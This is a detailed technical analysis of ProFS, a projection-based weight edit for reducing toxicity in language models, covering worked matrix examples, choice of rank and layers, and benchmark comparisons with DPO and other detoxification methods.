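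In a preference pair, the preferred answer often has qualities of its own. In HH-Golden these could include the level of detail that GPT-4 tends to give. The difference between the two answers then contains a second term, $Bf_i - Qq_i$, where the columns of *Q* are the directions of those qualities. SVD ignores signs, so it may return directions from *Q* as readily as from *B*. The edit would then remove qualities from the MLP blocks that the developer wanted to keep.

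Centring lessens this problem by making every row of *T* perpendicular to μ, the mean preferred activation. Any right singular vector with a nonzero singular value is then also perpendicular to μ, so the preferred texts average zero along every direction that the edit removes. Individual texts can still differ along those directions, however. If half the preferred answers lie at +2 along a removed direction and half at −2, the edit also removes whatever that difference represented.

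### Four pairs worked through

An example with three coordinates shows each step. Let the axes be the corpus mean, toxicity and topic, and let four pairs have the differences

$$T^0 = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 3 & 0.5\\ -1 & 3 & -0.5\\ 1 & 2 & 0.5\\ -1 & 2 & -0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

Every dispreferred text is 2 or 3 units more toxic than its partner. The small topic differences mean that the context hasn't cancelled completely. Projecting away from the corpus mean sets the first column to zero. The remaining two columns have no cross term, because the topic differences change sign from pair to pair while the toxic ones don't, so on the last two axes

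$$T^\top T = \begin{pmatrix}26 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The singular values are about 5.1 for toxicity and 1 for topic. With *k* = 1, *P* is the projection onto the toxic axis. Take a layer with just two value vectors, (2, 3, 1) and (1, −1, 4), as the columns of *W*:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}2 & 1\\ 3 & -1\\ 1 & 4\end{pmatrix}, \qquad (I-P)W = \begin{pmatrix}2 & 1\\ 0 & 0\\ 1 & 4\end{pmatrix}.$$

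The edit zeroes the toxic row and leaves the others unchanged, so no combination of these two value vectors can now write along the toxic axis. With *k* = 2, the edit would also zero the topic row, and the layer could write only along the corpus mean.

The second value vector has −1 on the toxic axis, so it was pushing the stream away from toxicity, and the edit also removes that push. If an input weights the two vectors by 0.5 and 2, the block's output on the toxic axis is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 before the edit and 0 afterwards, so the edit makes the output slightly more toxic. A layer whose value vectors mainly oppose toxicity would be the wrong one to edit, and the singular vectors alone aren't enough to identify such a layer.

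### Centring

In the example, centring makes no difference at *k* = 1, because toxicity is also the top direction of $T^0$. Centring becomes essential when the two texts of a pair differ a lot along the corpus mean. If the ±1 entries in the first column are changed to ±6, the top direction of $T^0$ is almost purely the corpus mean, with a squared singular value of 145, compared with 26 for toxicity. An edit with *k* = 1 would then remove the corpus mean and leave the toxicity in place.

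GPT-2 appears to be closer to that second case. When Uppaal and colleagues skipped the centring, the results changed as follows:

| GPT-2 medium, 500 pairs | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 48.00% | 29.70 |
| ProFS | 26.83% | 32.50 |
| ProFS without centring | 9.91% | 94.89 |

The version without centring has by far the lowest toxicity score, but its perplexity is three times that of the original model and it produces nonsense. Given "The quick brown fox", the centred model continued with the usual sentence about the lazy dog, while the uncentred one continued with an urchin and an invented Latin name. The uncentred model also continued "Bloody Sunday" with repeated code fragments. Its toxicity score is low because the score comes from a classifier that rates the model's continuations, and the classifier rates gibberish as mostly non-toxic. A toxicity score is therefore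 meaningful only alongside the perplexity and a sample of the output.

The damage makes sense because μ promotes commas, "and" and "the". Centring ensures that *P*μ = 0, so every value vector keeps its component along μ. It is less certain how well centring protects text unlike Wikipedia's, because the preferred texts continue sentences from Wikipedia and the perplexity test also uses Wikipedia text. A model meant for conversation or code might rely on a different average direction, so it would be sensible to estimate μ from the kind of text the model will write, or at least to measure perplexity on that text.

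The paper and the project page differ on which mean to use in this step. The formula in the paper uses the mean of the preferred activations. On the project page, Uppaal and colleagues first describe the same mean, but beside the formula they define μ as the mean of the difference matrix. Taken literally, that definition would remove the direction the method is meant to find. In the example above, the mean difference is (0, 2.5, 0), which lies along the toxic axis.

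A variant in the paper's appendix drops the first singular vector of $T^0$ and keeps the next *k*. It matches the formula only if that first vector is μ. Uppaal and colleagues state in a footnote that it is, but the measurements they cite are of other matrices. They took the toxic and non-toxic activations separately and found that the top singular vector of each set almost coincides with the set's mean. This is expected of any set of vectors whose mean is large compared with their spread, and it doesn't determine the top direction of the differences. In the four-pair example, dropping the first singular vector would discard the toxicity direction and keep a mixture of corpus mean and topic, so the formula in step 3 is the safe version.

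### Choosing the rank

The traditional way to choose a rank is to plot the singular values in descending order and look for an elbow, the point after which they level off. People disagree about where the elbow is, and the method is known to be inaccurate in high dimensions. Uppaal and colleagues instead start with ScreeNot, a 2023 procedure by Donoho, Gavish and Romanov. It computes a cut-off for the singular values, chosen to give the best low-rank approximation of the underlying signal when the noise may be correlated. Uppaal's team ran it on each layer with 50 pairs, allowing a rank of at most 10. It mostly returned 2 or 3, and sometimes 4 or 5.

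They used ScreeNot's rank only as a first estimate, because ScreeNot estimates how many directions stand out from noise, and these include strong topic directions as well as toxic ones. They chose the final rank by cross-validation, trying different values and testing the edited model on held-out data. This gave *k* = 2 for GPT-2 and *k* = 10 for Mistral 7B, its fine-tuned variant, OPT 6.7B and GPT-J 6B.

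The vocabulary readout at layer 14 supports *k* = 2, since only the first two directions gave profanity. But layer 14 is just below the layers edited in the main experiment. At layer 16, which is edited, the third direction gives "genitals", "sexually" and "illegally", along with the more puzzling "nearby" and "adjoining". Uppaal and colleagues label it toxic. Ordinary content begins with the fourth direction, whose top tokens include "manually", "instructions" and "inserted". Using *k* = 2 at every edited layer therefore leaves a toxic direction at layer 16, which fits with ScreeNot's estimates varying between layers. Choosing a separate rank for each layer seems an obvious improvement and would need no new data.

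The choice of *k* = 10 has less support. It is five times the rank used for GPT-2, but the larger models have 4,096-dimensional activations, compared with 1,024 for GPT-2, so the edit removes about 0.2% of the dimensions in both cases. Ten is also the upper limit that Uppaal and colleagues gave ScreeNot. If they applied the same limit in the cross-validation, the best rank could be higher. They report how toxicity depends on centring and layers, but not on rank, so readers can't tell whether 5 or 20 would have worked as well.

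Uppaal and colleagues also explain that a broad preference such as harmlessness needs more directions, and so a larger rank, because it is more complex than toxic vocabulary. This is plausible, but their settings don't test it, because they used *k* = 10 for Mistral on the toxicity pairs as well. On the same page they describe keeping only the directions that the readout shows to be toxic. Unlike taking the top *k*, this rule lets a developer skip a non-toxic third direction and keep a toxic fourth.

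### Choosing the layers

Two middle ranges of layers in GPT-2, set beside the ranges already mentioned, show a trade-off that the headline figure hides:

| Layers edited | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.00% | 29.70 |
| 1–10 | 74.63% | 38.41 |
| 5–15 | 44.81% | 30.06 |
| 10–20 | 32.04% | 30.37 |
| 15–24 | 26.83% | 32.50 |
| 1–24 | 49.80% | 46.25 |

Uppaal and colleagues conclude that editing only the higher layers preserves the model's capabilities better, but editing the middle ranges raises perplexity least. Editing layers 10 to 20 lowers toxicity by 16 percentage points and raises perplexity by 0.7. Editing layers 15 to 24 instead lowers toxicity by another 5 points and raises perplexity by a further 2.1. The better range depends on how much fluency the developer is willing to give up, and 10 to 20 looks like a good choice for a cautious first attempt.

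Editing layers 1 to 10 raised toxicity, which is odd for a method that removes toxic directions. Uppaal and colleagues attribute the difference between layers to what they process, with lower layers handling shallow features such as syntax and higher layers handling meaning. This would explain why the lower layers are a bad place to edit but not why toxicity rises. Perhaps the edit removes some of what steers the model away from toxicity, as in the four-pair example, or perhaps a damaged model is more likely to produce abuse in response to a provocative prompt. The result also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of almost 10 points. The figures for layers 1 to 24 roughly equal the harm from editing the lower layers plus the benefit from editing the upper ones, so editing every layer can appear to have no effect on toxicity because two large effects cancel.

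Anyone trying to reproduce the experiments will run into a contradiction over $L_0$:

| Model | Starting layer in the main text | Layers edited according to the appendix |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 11 | 15–24 |
| GPT-J 6B | 11 | 10–28 |
| Mistral 7B, its variant and OPT 6.7B | 15 | 20–32 |

For GPT-2 the appendix is almost certainly right, because the main result of 26.83% is identical to the result for layers 15 to 24. The 11 matches the separate experiment on adding up the effects of single layers, so it may have come from there. For the 32-layer models there is no such check. The two possible starting layers, 15 and 20, are five layers apart, which is a lot considering how much the choice mattered in GPT-2. It's best to compare both on held-out prompts.

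### Editing only the MLP blocks

ProFS edits the MLP blocks because earlier work had found readable concepts in their value vectors. This isn't evidence that toxicity comes mainly from those blocks, and Uppaal and colleagues list the omission of attention as a limitation. Their comparisons include Toxification Reversal, a 2023 method that steers the activations of attention heads, the parts of an attention block that each move their own information between tokens. It leaves the weights unchanged, yet it reduced GPT-2's toxicity to 27.94%, about the same as ProFS. So it seems that one can reduce toxicity by editing MLP weights or by steering attention heads, and perhaps reduce it further by intervening on both MLP and attention blocks.

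Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, compared the two kinds of component directly, though for other behaviours. Their method starts from a steering vector for each block, which is a difference of means that points towards the desired behaviour. It uses this vector to decide how to change the weights of every attention head and every single value vector. If $W_i$ is the output matrix of one such component and $\hat v_i$ is the steering vector scaled to length one, the change is

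$$\Delta W_i = \lambda_i\,\hat v_i\hat k_i^\top, \qquad \hat k_i = \frac{W_i^\top\hat v_i}{\lVert W_i^\top\hat v_i\rVert} .$$

The strength $\lambda_i$ depends on the cosine between the steering vector and the component's average output. If the component's output usually points along the steering vector, the edit strengthens the component in that direction, and if the output usually points the opposite way, the edit weakens the component. If the cosine is below a threshold, $\lambda_i$ is zero and the component's weights don't change. The developer sets separate penalties for attention and MLP edits.

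This is close to ProFS, as one can see by substituting $\hat k_i$ into the formula:

$$W_i + \Delta W_i = \left(I + \frac{\lambda_i}{\lVert W_i^\top\hat v_i\rVert}\,\hat v_i\hat v_i^\top\right)W_i .$$

With $\lambda_i = -\lVert W_i^\top\hat v_i\rVert$, the bracket becomes $I - \hat v_i\hat v_i^\top$, which is the ProFS edit with *k* = 1. ProFS applies this edit to every value vector in the chosen layers and leaves every attention head unchanged. Steer2Edit lets the edit strength $\lambda_i$ vary across components, so it can show which ones are worth editing.

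Sun and colleagues found that editing attention heads in Gemma-2-2B-IT and LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct raised truthfulness more than editing MLPs did, with a similar loss of performance on other tasks. They measured truthfulness on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, by counting how often the model gave the true answer a higher probability than a false one. To compare the two kinds of component, they varied the penalty on one while switching off edits to the other. In Gemma, MLP edits had so little effect that the researchers left them out of the final search. Most of the useful edits in Gemma were negative, so they weakened heads that made false answers more likely. In LLaMA-3, the best edit raised truthfulness from 40.3% to 53.1% and lowered average accuracy on three unrelated tests from 65.8% to 62.7%.

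Refusal of harmful requests, in LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct, also depended mainly on a few attention heads in the later layers. But in two models trained to reason at length, shortening the reasoning took many small MLP edits across the network, and attention edits barely helped. So whether to edit attention or MLP blocks depends on the behaviour, and Sun and colleagues didn't test toxicity.

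The comparison isn't perfectly even. A head is a whole matrix and an MLP component is a single vector, so a threshold on each component allows different amounts of change in the two. But they tried a range of penalties, and the result reversed for reasoning length, which shows that the method doesn't automatically favour attention.

When they removed the threshold, so that every component received some change, LLaMA-3's accuracy on the unrelated tests fell to zero. ProFS also edits every value vector in its layers, but its projection can only remove what a vector already writes along a direction, whereas these updates can add to it. This probably explains why ProFS avoids a similar loss of accuracy. One could easily combine the two ideas by applying the ProFS projection to the output matrices of attention heads in the same layers, and then check whether toxicity falls further than perplexity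 rises.

### Symptoms of a bad setting

| What happens after the edit | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity drops sharply, perplexity multiplies, the text falls apart | The direction of μ is in the edit | Compute $v_i\cdot\mu$ for each direction, which should be zero up to rounding |
| Toxicity and perplexity both rise | The edit starts too low in the network | Raise $L_0$ |
| Toxicity hardly changes, perplexity rises a lot | Harm from lower layers cancels the benefit from higher ones | Edit the two halves of the range separately |
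| Toxicity and perplexity hardly change | The rank is too low, or the top directions aren't toxic | Read the word lists, including those of the next few directions |
| Toxicity falls, but the model loses skills or aspects of its style | The rank is too high | Remove the directions whose words look ordinary |

The first three rows reflect measurements on GPT-2. The two rows about rank are based on a general warning from Uppaal and colleagues that removing too few directions leaves toxicity behind and removing too many takes away capabilities or "subtle stylistic traits". They give no figures for either problem. A loss of style is the most likely to go unnoticed, since perplexity on Wikipedia text wouldn't show it. To detect it, a developer has to compare the model's answers before and after the edit on the kind of prompt it will get in use.

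When the cause of a rise in perplexity isn't clear, a random control can help. The developer draws *k* random perpendicular directions, removes their components along μ, makes them perpendicular again and edits the same layers with them. Uppaal and colleagues don't report this test. Random directions should hardly affect the output, because they make up such a small part of the space. If perplexity rises about as much as it did with the singular vectors, the edit's rank is too high for those layers, and the developer should change the layers or lower *k*. If perplexity hardly changes, the singular vectors carry information the model uses, and the developer can look for it in the word lists.

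## Testing the weight edit against DPO

Uppaal and colleagues compared ProFS with DPO on five models. To measure toxicity, they had each model continue the 1,199 openings in the challenge set of RealToxicityPrompts, which tend to provoke toxic text, and scored the continuations with Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier. To check for damage, they measured perplexity on WikiText-2. They also ran the four larger models on seven standard zero-shot tests (with no worked examples in the prompts) of reading comprehension, inference, common sense and school science.

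### What the scores can miss

The most serious gap in the evaluation is toxic meaning expressed without toxic words. A classifier such as Detoxify easily detects swearing and slurs, but it can miss a polite argument that some group of people deserves no rights. This could favor ProFS, because the directions it removes from GPT-2 read largely as lists of swear words. A model that stopped using abusive words but still expressed the same toxic opinions would score well. The scored texts are also short. *Projecting Out the Malice* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) follows the same procedure and describes it as scoring only the first ten tokens that the model generates. Ten tokens can contain an insult but rarely an argument, and the score usually misses abuse that starts in the second sentence.

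Perplexity on WikiText-2 wouldn't reveal damage to the model's conversation or code. In the seven zero-shot tests, the model only chooses among given answers, so these tests can't detect repetitive or evasive writing.

### Results on five models

ProFS used 500 preference pairs and DPO used 2,000. Each figure for an altered model is an average over three runs, each with a different random sample of the data.

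| Model | Toxicity (%), unedited | DPO | ProFS | Perplexity, unedited | DPO | ProFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 48.00 | 36.36 | 26.83 | 29.70 | 29.86 | 32.50 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.45 | 36.42 | 30.40 | 7.49 | 7.52 | 7.99 |
| Mistral-SFT 7B | 33.45 | 23.96 | 26.03 | 8.22 | 8.38 | 8.83 |
| OPT 6.7B | 46.47 | 45.31 | 43.49 | 14.67 | 14.37 | 13.83 |
| GPT-J 6B | 45.31 | 43.67 | 37.36 | 13.24 | 13.96 | 14.53 |

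ProFS reached lower toxicity than DPO on four of the five models using a quarter of the data. DPO was ahead by two points on the fifth, Mistral-SFT, the fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B. On OPT, neither method reduced toxicity much, and ProFS's lead of 1.8 points is only slightly larger than its standard deviation of 1.4 points between runs.

ProFS also did more damage. It raised perplexity by 7 to 10% on every model except OPT, while DPO changed it by about 2% or less on every model except GPT-J. (On OPT, perplexity fell under both methods, for no obvious reason.)

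The average scores on the seven tests hardly changed, but two of the published averages for Mistral 7B don't match the individual scores. Those scores average 64.55 for DPO and 63.18 for ProFS, but the paper prints 65.32 and 63.59. The unedited model averages 64.23, so ProFS lowered the average by 1.1 points, rather than the 0.6 calculated from the printed average.

Although the averages don't show it, ProFS lowered the score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, by 0.6 to 2.0 points in all four models. DPO never changed it by more than about half a point. ProFS also raised the score in all four models on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely continuation of a scene. Any one of these changes could be noise, but the repeated drop on BoolQ suggests that the edit makes models slightly worse at reading a passage closely. The largest single loss was 3 points for Mistral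 7B on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to.

### Sample size and running time

The advantage of ProFS is clearest when data are scarce. On GPT-2 medium, the sample size had the following effect:

| Pairs | Toxicity (%), DPO | Toxicity (%), ProFS | Perplexity, DPO | Perplexity, ProFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.00 | 48.00 | 29.70 | 29.70 |
| 5 | 47.85 | 40.68 | 29.71 | 31.19 |
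| 10 | 47.72 | 42.57 | 29.70 | 31.20 |
| 20 | 47.52 | 38.65 | 29.70 | 31.95 |
| 50 | 47.38 | 30.64 | 29.75 | 31.37 |
| 100 | 46.12 | 28.62 | 29.69 | 32.37 |
| 500 | 37.61 | 26.83 | 29.78 | 32.50 |
| 1,000 | 37.61 | 26.62 | 29.78 | 32.26 |

With 50 pairs, ProFS achieved about four fifths of the reduction it achieved with 500, while DPO achieved almost no reduction. Results from five or ten pairs varied between runs by 4 to 7 points, so they are unreliable. Uppaal and colleagues conclude that DPO needs orders of magnitude more data to perform similarly, but in their experiments DPO never matched the 50-pair score of ProFS. It did no better with 1,000 pairs than with 500, and only slightly better with 2,000. If more data had stopped helping, something else was probably limiting DPO, most likely the training settings.

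Using five preference pairs for the edit raises perplexity more than half as much as using 500. Going from 50 pairs to 500 lowers toxicity by another 3.8 points but raises perplexity by another 1.1, a change that some developers would not find worthwhile.

These counts also exclude the data needed to choose the rank by cross-validation. A developer with only 50 pairs in total must either set some aside for this or use the rank from published work on a similar model.

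With 500 pairs, DPO took 187 seconds on GPT-2 medium, and ProFS took 16 on the same graphics card. They used about the same amount of graphics memory, but ProFS used nearly twice as much system memory (6.8 GB against 3.5 GB). Because DPO took only about three minutes, the time saved matters mainly for larger models or for people who make many edits, and the paper gives no times for the larger models. The 16 seconds cover a single edit and exclude the search for a good rank and layer range.

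### Other ways to reduce toxicity

Uppaal and colleagues also ran three other methods on GPT-2 medium. KTO is a training method like DPO, but it learns from single answers marked good or bad instead of from pairs. Toxification Reversal steers attention heads while the model runs. DExperts adjusts the probability of each next token using two other models, one trained on toxic text and one on non-toxic text. For this comparison, they measured fluency as the perplexity of the generated text under a larger model, GPT-2 XL.

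| Method | Toxicity (%) | Perplexity of the generated text |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 48.00 | 18.51 |
| KTO | 41.13 | – |
| DPO | 36.26 | 18.97 |
| Toxification Reversal | 27.94 | 18.73 |
| ProFS | 26.83 | 19.03 |
| DExperts | 13.87 | 26.43 |

(The DPO figure is 0.1 lower than in the main comparison, probably because of a misprint in one of the two.)

DExperts has by far the lowest toxicity, but its text is much less fluent and it must run the two extra models for every token. Toxification Reversal needs no preference data but runs the model twice, so ProFS's main practical advantage over it is speed. ProFS and DPO produce about equally fluent text here, so ProFS's higher WikiText-2 perplexity doesn't seem to make GPT-2's own writing much worse.

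### Preferences beyond toxicity

Developers generally use DPO to teach a model many preferences at once. To see whether ProFS can do the same, Uppaal and colleagues applied both methods to Mistral 7B with 500 pairs from HH-Golden. GPT-4o mini then scored the models' answers from 1 to 10 for qualities such as helpfulness, harmlessness and detail. The ProFS model's answers beat the original model's 78.2% of the time, compared with 74.1% for the DPO model's answers.

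The judge clearly preferred both methods' answers to the original model's, but the gap between their win rates is weak evidence that ProFS is better. The paper doesn't give the number of test prompts. If there were 500 and the two win rates were independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in eight. The judge also never compared the two methods' answers with each other.

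The check on the judge is also flawed. GPT-4o mini agreed with the labels of the training pairs 93.2% of the time, but GPT-4 wrote every preferred answer in those pairs. Because the two models are related, GPT-4o mini could reach high agreement just by favouring GPT-4's style.

The appendix adds results for PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset that sorts harmful requests and answers by type. Mistral 7B edited with 500 pairs beat the original model in all 19 categories listed, with win rates from 56% for mental manipulation to 88% for cybersecurity and an average of 74%. Every rate is a multiple of 2%, which suggests only 50 prompts per category. With so few prompts, a 56% win rate is not reliably different from 50%, and most of the differences between categories could be chance. "Insulting behaviour", the category closest to the toxicity data, was slightly below average at 70%. The appendix gives no DPO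 results for this dataset, so these results don't show which method works better.

Uppaal and colleagues give two examples of prompts that are toxic in meaning but contain no toxic words. When asked how to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi network without permission, the original Mistral 7B advised against it and then started to list the steps, while the model edited with HH-Golden replied only that this can't be done. When asked how to steal colleagues' bank passwords with a phishing site, the original model said it was impossible and began a muddled explanation of encryption. The edited model also said it was impossible, but then said that you could certainly try and would probably succeed, and finally that you would probably get caught.

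They present both of the edited model's answers as refusals and infer that it recognises malicious intent. The Wi-Fi answer fits that reading, although it claims the act is impossible rather than wrong. The phishing answer isn't a refusal, but the judge still preferred it, which is a reason to be wary of the win rates. Two hand-picked prompts can't establish whether ProFS reduces harmful content that avoids toxic words. Testing that would take a few hundred such requests, with people checking at least a sample of the scores.

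### Whether the comparison is fair

Uppaal and colleagues tuned ProFS but not DPO. For ProFS, they tried different ranks and, on GPT-2, compared five ranges of layers. The 26.83% figure comes from the range with the lowest toxicity, so it somewhat overstates ProFS's performance if they chose the range using the test prompts. For DPO, they used an earlier study's code and default settings, with β = 0.1. On the larger models they trained only LoRA adapters, which are small low-rank matrices added to each layer. They stopped training when the loss on held-out pairs no longer improved, which may not be when toxicity stops falling. They also used only 2,000 of the dataset's 24,576 pairs.

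Several signs suggest that DPO could have reduced toxicity further. It lowered toxicity by less than 2 points on OPT and GPT-J, and the GPT-2 results levelled off early. It also raised perplexity on GPT-2 by only 0.16, against 2.80 for ProFS, so a lower β or longer training might have reduced toxicity more without raising perplexity by more than ProFS did. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) reports that DPO guided by a text classifier cut toxicity from 0.23 to 0.11, or by about half, compared with about a quarter for DPO on GPT-2. The set-ups differ, so this is only a hint that DPO can do better.

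A gentler version of ProFS that edits layers 10 to 20 of GPT-2 still gave lower toxicity than an untuned DPO run (32.04% versus 36.36%), with similar perplexity (30.37 versus 29.86). Whether it does better than a well-tuned DPO run is unknown.

The choice of models also limits the result. GPT-2, GPT-J, OPT and Mistral 7B date from 2019 to 2023 and are base models, trained to continue text but not to answer users. DPO did better than the edit on the fifth model, Mistral-SFT, which is the closest to what people use. One case doesn't prove much, but the next tests should use fine-tuned models.

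### Tests by other researchers

The most useful independent test is by Duan and colleagues, who included ProFS and DPO as baselines for their own method, GLOSS. They have an interest in GLOSS doing well, but no obvious interest in whether ProFS beats DPO. Five of their six models date from 2024 and 2025, and the table shows four of these. Toxicity is the Detoxify score on RealToxicityPrompts, from 0 to 1:

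| Model | Toxicity, unedited | DPO | ProFS | GLOSS | Perplexity, unedited | DPO | ProFS | GLOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.452 | 0.392 | 0.317 | 0.253 | 10.60 | 11.28 | 12.47 | 11.38 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.469 | 0.292 | 0.227 | 0.214 | 9.67 | 9.92 | 10.75 | 10.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.427 | 0.275 | 0.296 | 0.245 | 9.71 | 10.71 | 11.59 | 11.16 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.424 | 0.291 | 0.231 | 0.228 | 15.76 | 15.16 | 18.76 | 17.37 |

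ProFS again reduced toxicity more than DPO on three of these four models, all except Llama 3.1. On a second, multilingual set of prompts, ProFS was well ahead on Llama 3.1 and Qwen3-14B and very slightly behind on the other two. So its lower toxicity isn't limited to old models. However, its side effects were worse than in the original experiments. ProFS raised perplexity by 11 to 19% and lowered a separate fluency score from about 5.4 to 4.2 on both Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, while DPO kept that score above 5.2 on all four models.

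This test probably doesn't remove the doubt about tuning. *GloSS over Toxicity* (2025), an earlier paper on the same method, describes tuning the rank and starting layer of ProFS but running DPO at the familiar defaults, again with 500 and 2,000 pairs. If Duan and colleagues used the same set-up, their comparison has the same bias as the original.

One proposed explanation for the loss of fluency is that ProFS edits every layer from its starting point to the end, even where the top singular direction isn't toxic. In the small Qwen3-0.6B, that direction corresponded to swear words in several middle layers, but to "Conference" and "Broadcasting" in the last one. In a model like this, ProFS would remove ordinary content from the final layers. GLOSS extracts candidate directions from each layer as ProFS does, but keeps only those whose top tokens include many entries from a list of bad words.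 It combines these directions into one subspace and removes it from all the layers it edits.

Without the filter, perplexity on Qwen3-8B was 15.24 instead of 11.38, and toxicity was also higher. This supports reading the word lists before removing anything. But a method that picks directions by their swear words is even more likely to miss toxic meaning in polite language, and the Detoxify score would not show that.

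Duan and colleagues also ran a random control, which the original study lacks. Removing a random subspace of the same size left toxicity about the same, so the reduction does come from the particular directions that GLOSS finds. More surprisingly, removing the random subspace raised Qwen3-8B's perplexity to 13.83, so either the subspace was large or projection harms these models regardless of which directions are removed.

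In the same tests, a simple alternative called Self-Examination often did better than ProFS. It has a model check a draft answer for harmful content before the user sees it. It scored 0.243 on Qwen3-8B and 0.248 on Llama 3.1, well below ProFS (lower is better), and left perplexity unchanged because it doesn't change the weights. ProFS did better on Qwen3-14B and Gemma 2. The check requires extra computation for every answer, but a developer who can accept that has little reason to start with a weight edit.

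*A Data-Centric Approach for Safe and Secure Large Language Models* (2025) found that ProFS reduced toxicity and jailbreaking (using prompts to get around a model's safeguards), though slightly less than the paper's own method, which rewrites text with a separate model. The paper may have tested a different version of ProFS, because it describes a filter trained on classifier-labelled text, while the published ProFS method uses ready-made pairs and involves no training.

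*Where Does Toxicity Live?* (2026) examines another weight edit, TRNE, which has an adjustable strength. At high strength on ten layers of Gemma-2-2B-it, TRNE raised perplexity from 29.9 to 1,744.6 and increased toxicity by 21 percentage points. ProFS has no strength setting that a developer could set too high, but the result is another reason to choose the layers anew for each model family.

In *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, the broadest recent comparison of such methods, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) list ProFS as the only weight edit among 27 methods. They don't test it because they consider filtering toxic content outside their focus on safety. The newest models with published ProFS results seem to be the Qwen3 models from 2025.

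## What happens when preference labels are wrong

People who label preference data make slips, and they also disagree about what counts as toxic. Uppaal and colleagues claim that wrong labels harm DPO but leave ProFS "almost entirely unaffected", even if half of the pairs are mislabelled. To test this, they took 500 toxicity pairs, swapped the labels in a growing share of them, and applied both methods to GPT-2 medium. Each figure is an average over three runs:

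| Flipped pairs | Toxicity (%), DPO | Toxicity (%), ProFS | Perplexity, DPO | Perplexity, ProFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37.61 | 26.83 | 29.78 | 32.50 |
| 10% | 42.08 | 26.50 | 29.58 | 32.19 |
| 20% | 44.61 | 26.71 | 29.70 | 32.14 |
| 30% | 45.84 | 26.81 | 29.73 | 32.06 |
| 40% | 47.98 | 27.31 | 29.84 | 31.97 |
| 50% | 51.40 | 28.15 | 29.95 | 31.96 |

The unedited model's toxicity is 48.00%. DPO no longer reduces it when 40% of the labels are flipped, and increases it when 50% are. With ProFS, toxicity rises by only 1.3 points over the whole range of flip rates, which is within the usual variation between runs. With half the labels wrong, ProFS still gives a toxicity 9 points lower than DPO does with all of them right.

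The experiment used one small model from 2019 and an untuned DPO baseline, and no later study seems to have repeated it on a newer model. But the ProFS result needs little experimental support, because it follows from the algebra.

### Why flips leave the edit alone

A flip swaps $d_i$ and $p_i$, which turns row $t_i$ of the difference matrix into $-t_i$. ProFS takes its directions from $T^\top T$, the sum of the products $t_it_i^\top$, and

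$$(-t_i)(-t_i)^\top = t_it_i^\top .$$

The sum stays the same, so the right singular vectors, their ranking and the projection *P* do too. This is true for every set of flips and not just on average, so it covers deliberate sabotage as well as random slips. (SEA keeps the two sides of each pair in separate matrices, so the argument doesn't carry over to it.)

Take the four-pair example used earlier to introduce the weight edit, and flip pairs 1 and 3. The columns for toxicity and topic change as follows:

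$$\begin{pmatrix}3 & 0.5\\ 3 & -0.5\\ 2 & 0.5\\ 2 & -0.5\end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix}-3 & -0.5\\ 3 & -0.5\\ -2 & -0.5\\ 2 & -0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both matrices give $T^\top T$ = diag(26, 1), so the top direction is still toxicity. The difference of means, however, moves from (2.5, 0) to (0, −0.5), because the toxic differences now cancel and the topic differences no longer do. With the wrong labels, a developer who projected out the difference of means would remove topic instead of toxicity.

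The invariance has two conditions. The first is that the decomposition uses the rows without subtracting their mean difference *m*. Subtracting it would leave the covariance $C = T^\top T/N - mm^\top$, which depends on the labels because *m* does. With correct labels, *C* in the example is diag(0.25, 0.25), so toxicity and topic have equal variance. After the two flips, it is diag(6.5, 0) and toxicity stands out clearly. The wrong labels help here because they stop the subtraction from removing the toxicity difference that all the rows share.

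The other condition concerns the corpus mean μ, which Uppaal and colleagues treat as fixed in their derivation but compute from the texts labelled preferred. After some flips, these include toxic texts. If a random share *r* of the labels is wrong, μ moves on average to μ + *rm*. This matters little if the two classes have nearly the same mean direction, and Uppaal and colleagues measured almost perfect overlap between them in GPT-2. Suppose the preferred activations in the example average (20, 0, 0) and the dispreferred ones (20, 2.5, 0). Flipping half the labels at random then tilts μ by less than 4 degrees on average, and the edit misses about 6% of the toxic component.

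The small changes in the ProFS columns may come from this tilt or from differences between random samples. If every run had used the same pairs and the same μ, the rows of the table would be identical, but perplexity falls slightly at each step. A developer can make the invariance exact by computing μ from both sides of the pairs together, since flipping labels doesn't change that average. The 50% row gives a rough idea of how this would affect the results, because μ is already close to the pooled mean when half the labels are flipped.

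### How flips weaken DPO

At the start of DPO training, the model is identical to the reference, so every pair has the same weight and a flip just reverses the sign of that pair's contribution to the gradient. If *g* is the gradient with correct labels, the expected gradient at flip rate *r* is

$$(1-r)\,g - r\,g = (1-2r)\,g .$$

Flipping 20% of the preference labels shortens the expected gradient by 40%, and flipping 50% reduces it to zero. The expected difference of means shrinks by the same proportion.

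This gives a rough prediction for the whole of training, if we assume the benefit shrinks in proportion to the first gradient. With correct labels, DPO lowered GPT-2's toxicity by 10.39 percentage points. With 20% of the labels flipped, it should keep 60% of that reduction, for a toxicity of 41.8%. Uppaal and colleagues observed 44.61%, so the flips did more harm than predicted.

A likely reason is that the weights change as the model learns. Let *p* be the probability that the model assigns to the true order of a pair. A correct label pushes the model in the right direction with weight 1 − *p*, and a wrong label pushes it in the wrong direction with weight *p*. The average push is therefore

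$$(1-r)(1-p) - rp = 1 - r - p .$$

At the start *p* is 0.5, and the push is half of 1 − 2*r*, as before. It reaches zero when *p* = 1 − *r*. At 20% flips, training stalls once the model is 80% sure of the true order, whereas with correct labels it would continue. So flips slow DPO down and also limit how far it can go. (The formula treats all pairs alike. A model that memorises individual wrong labels would do worse.)

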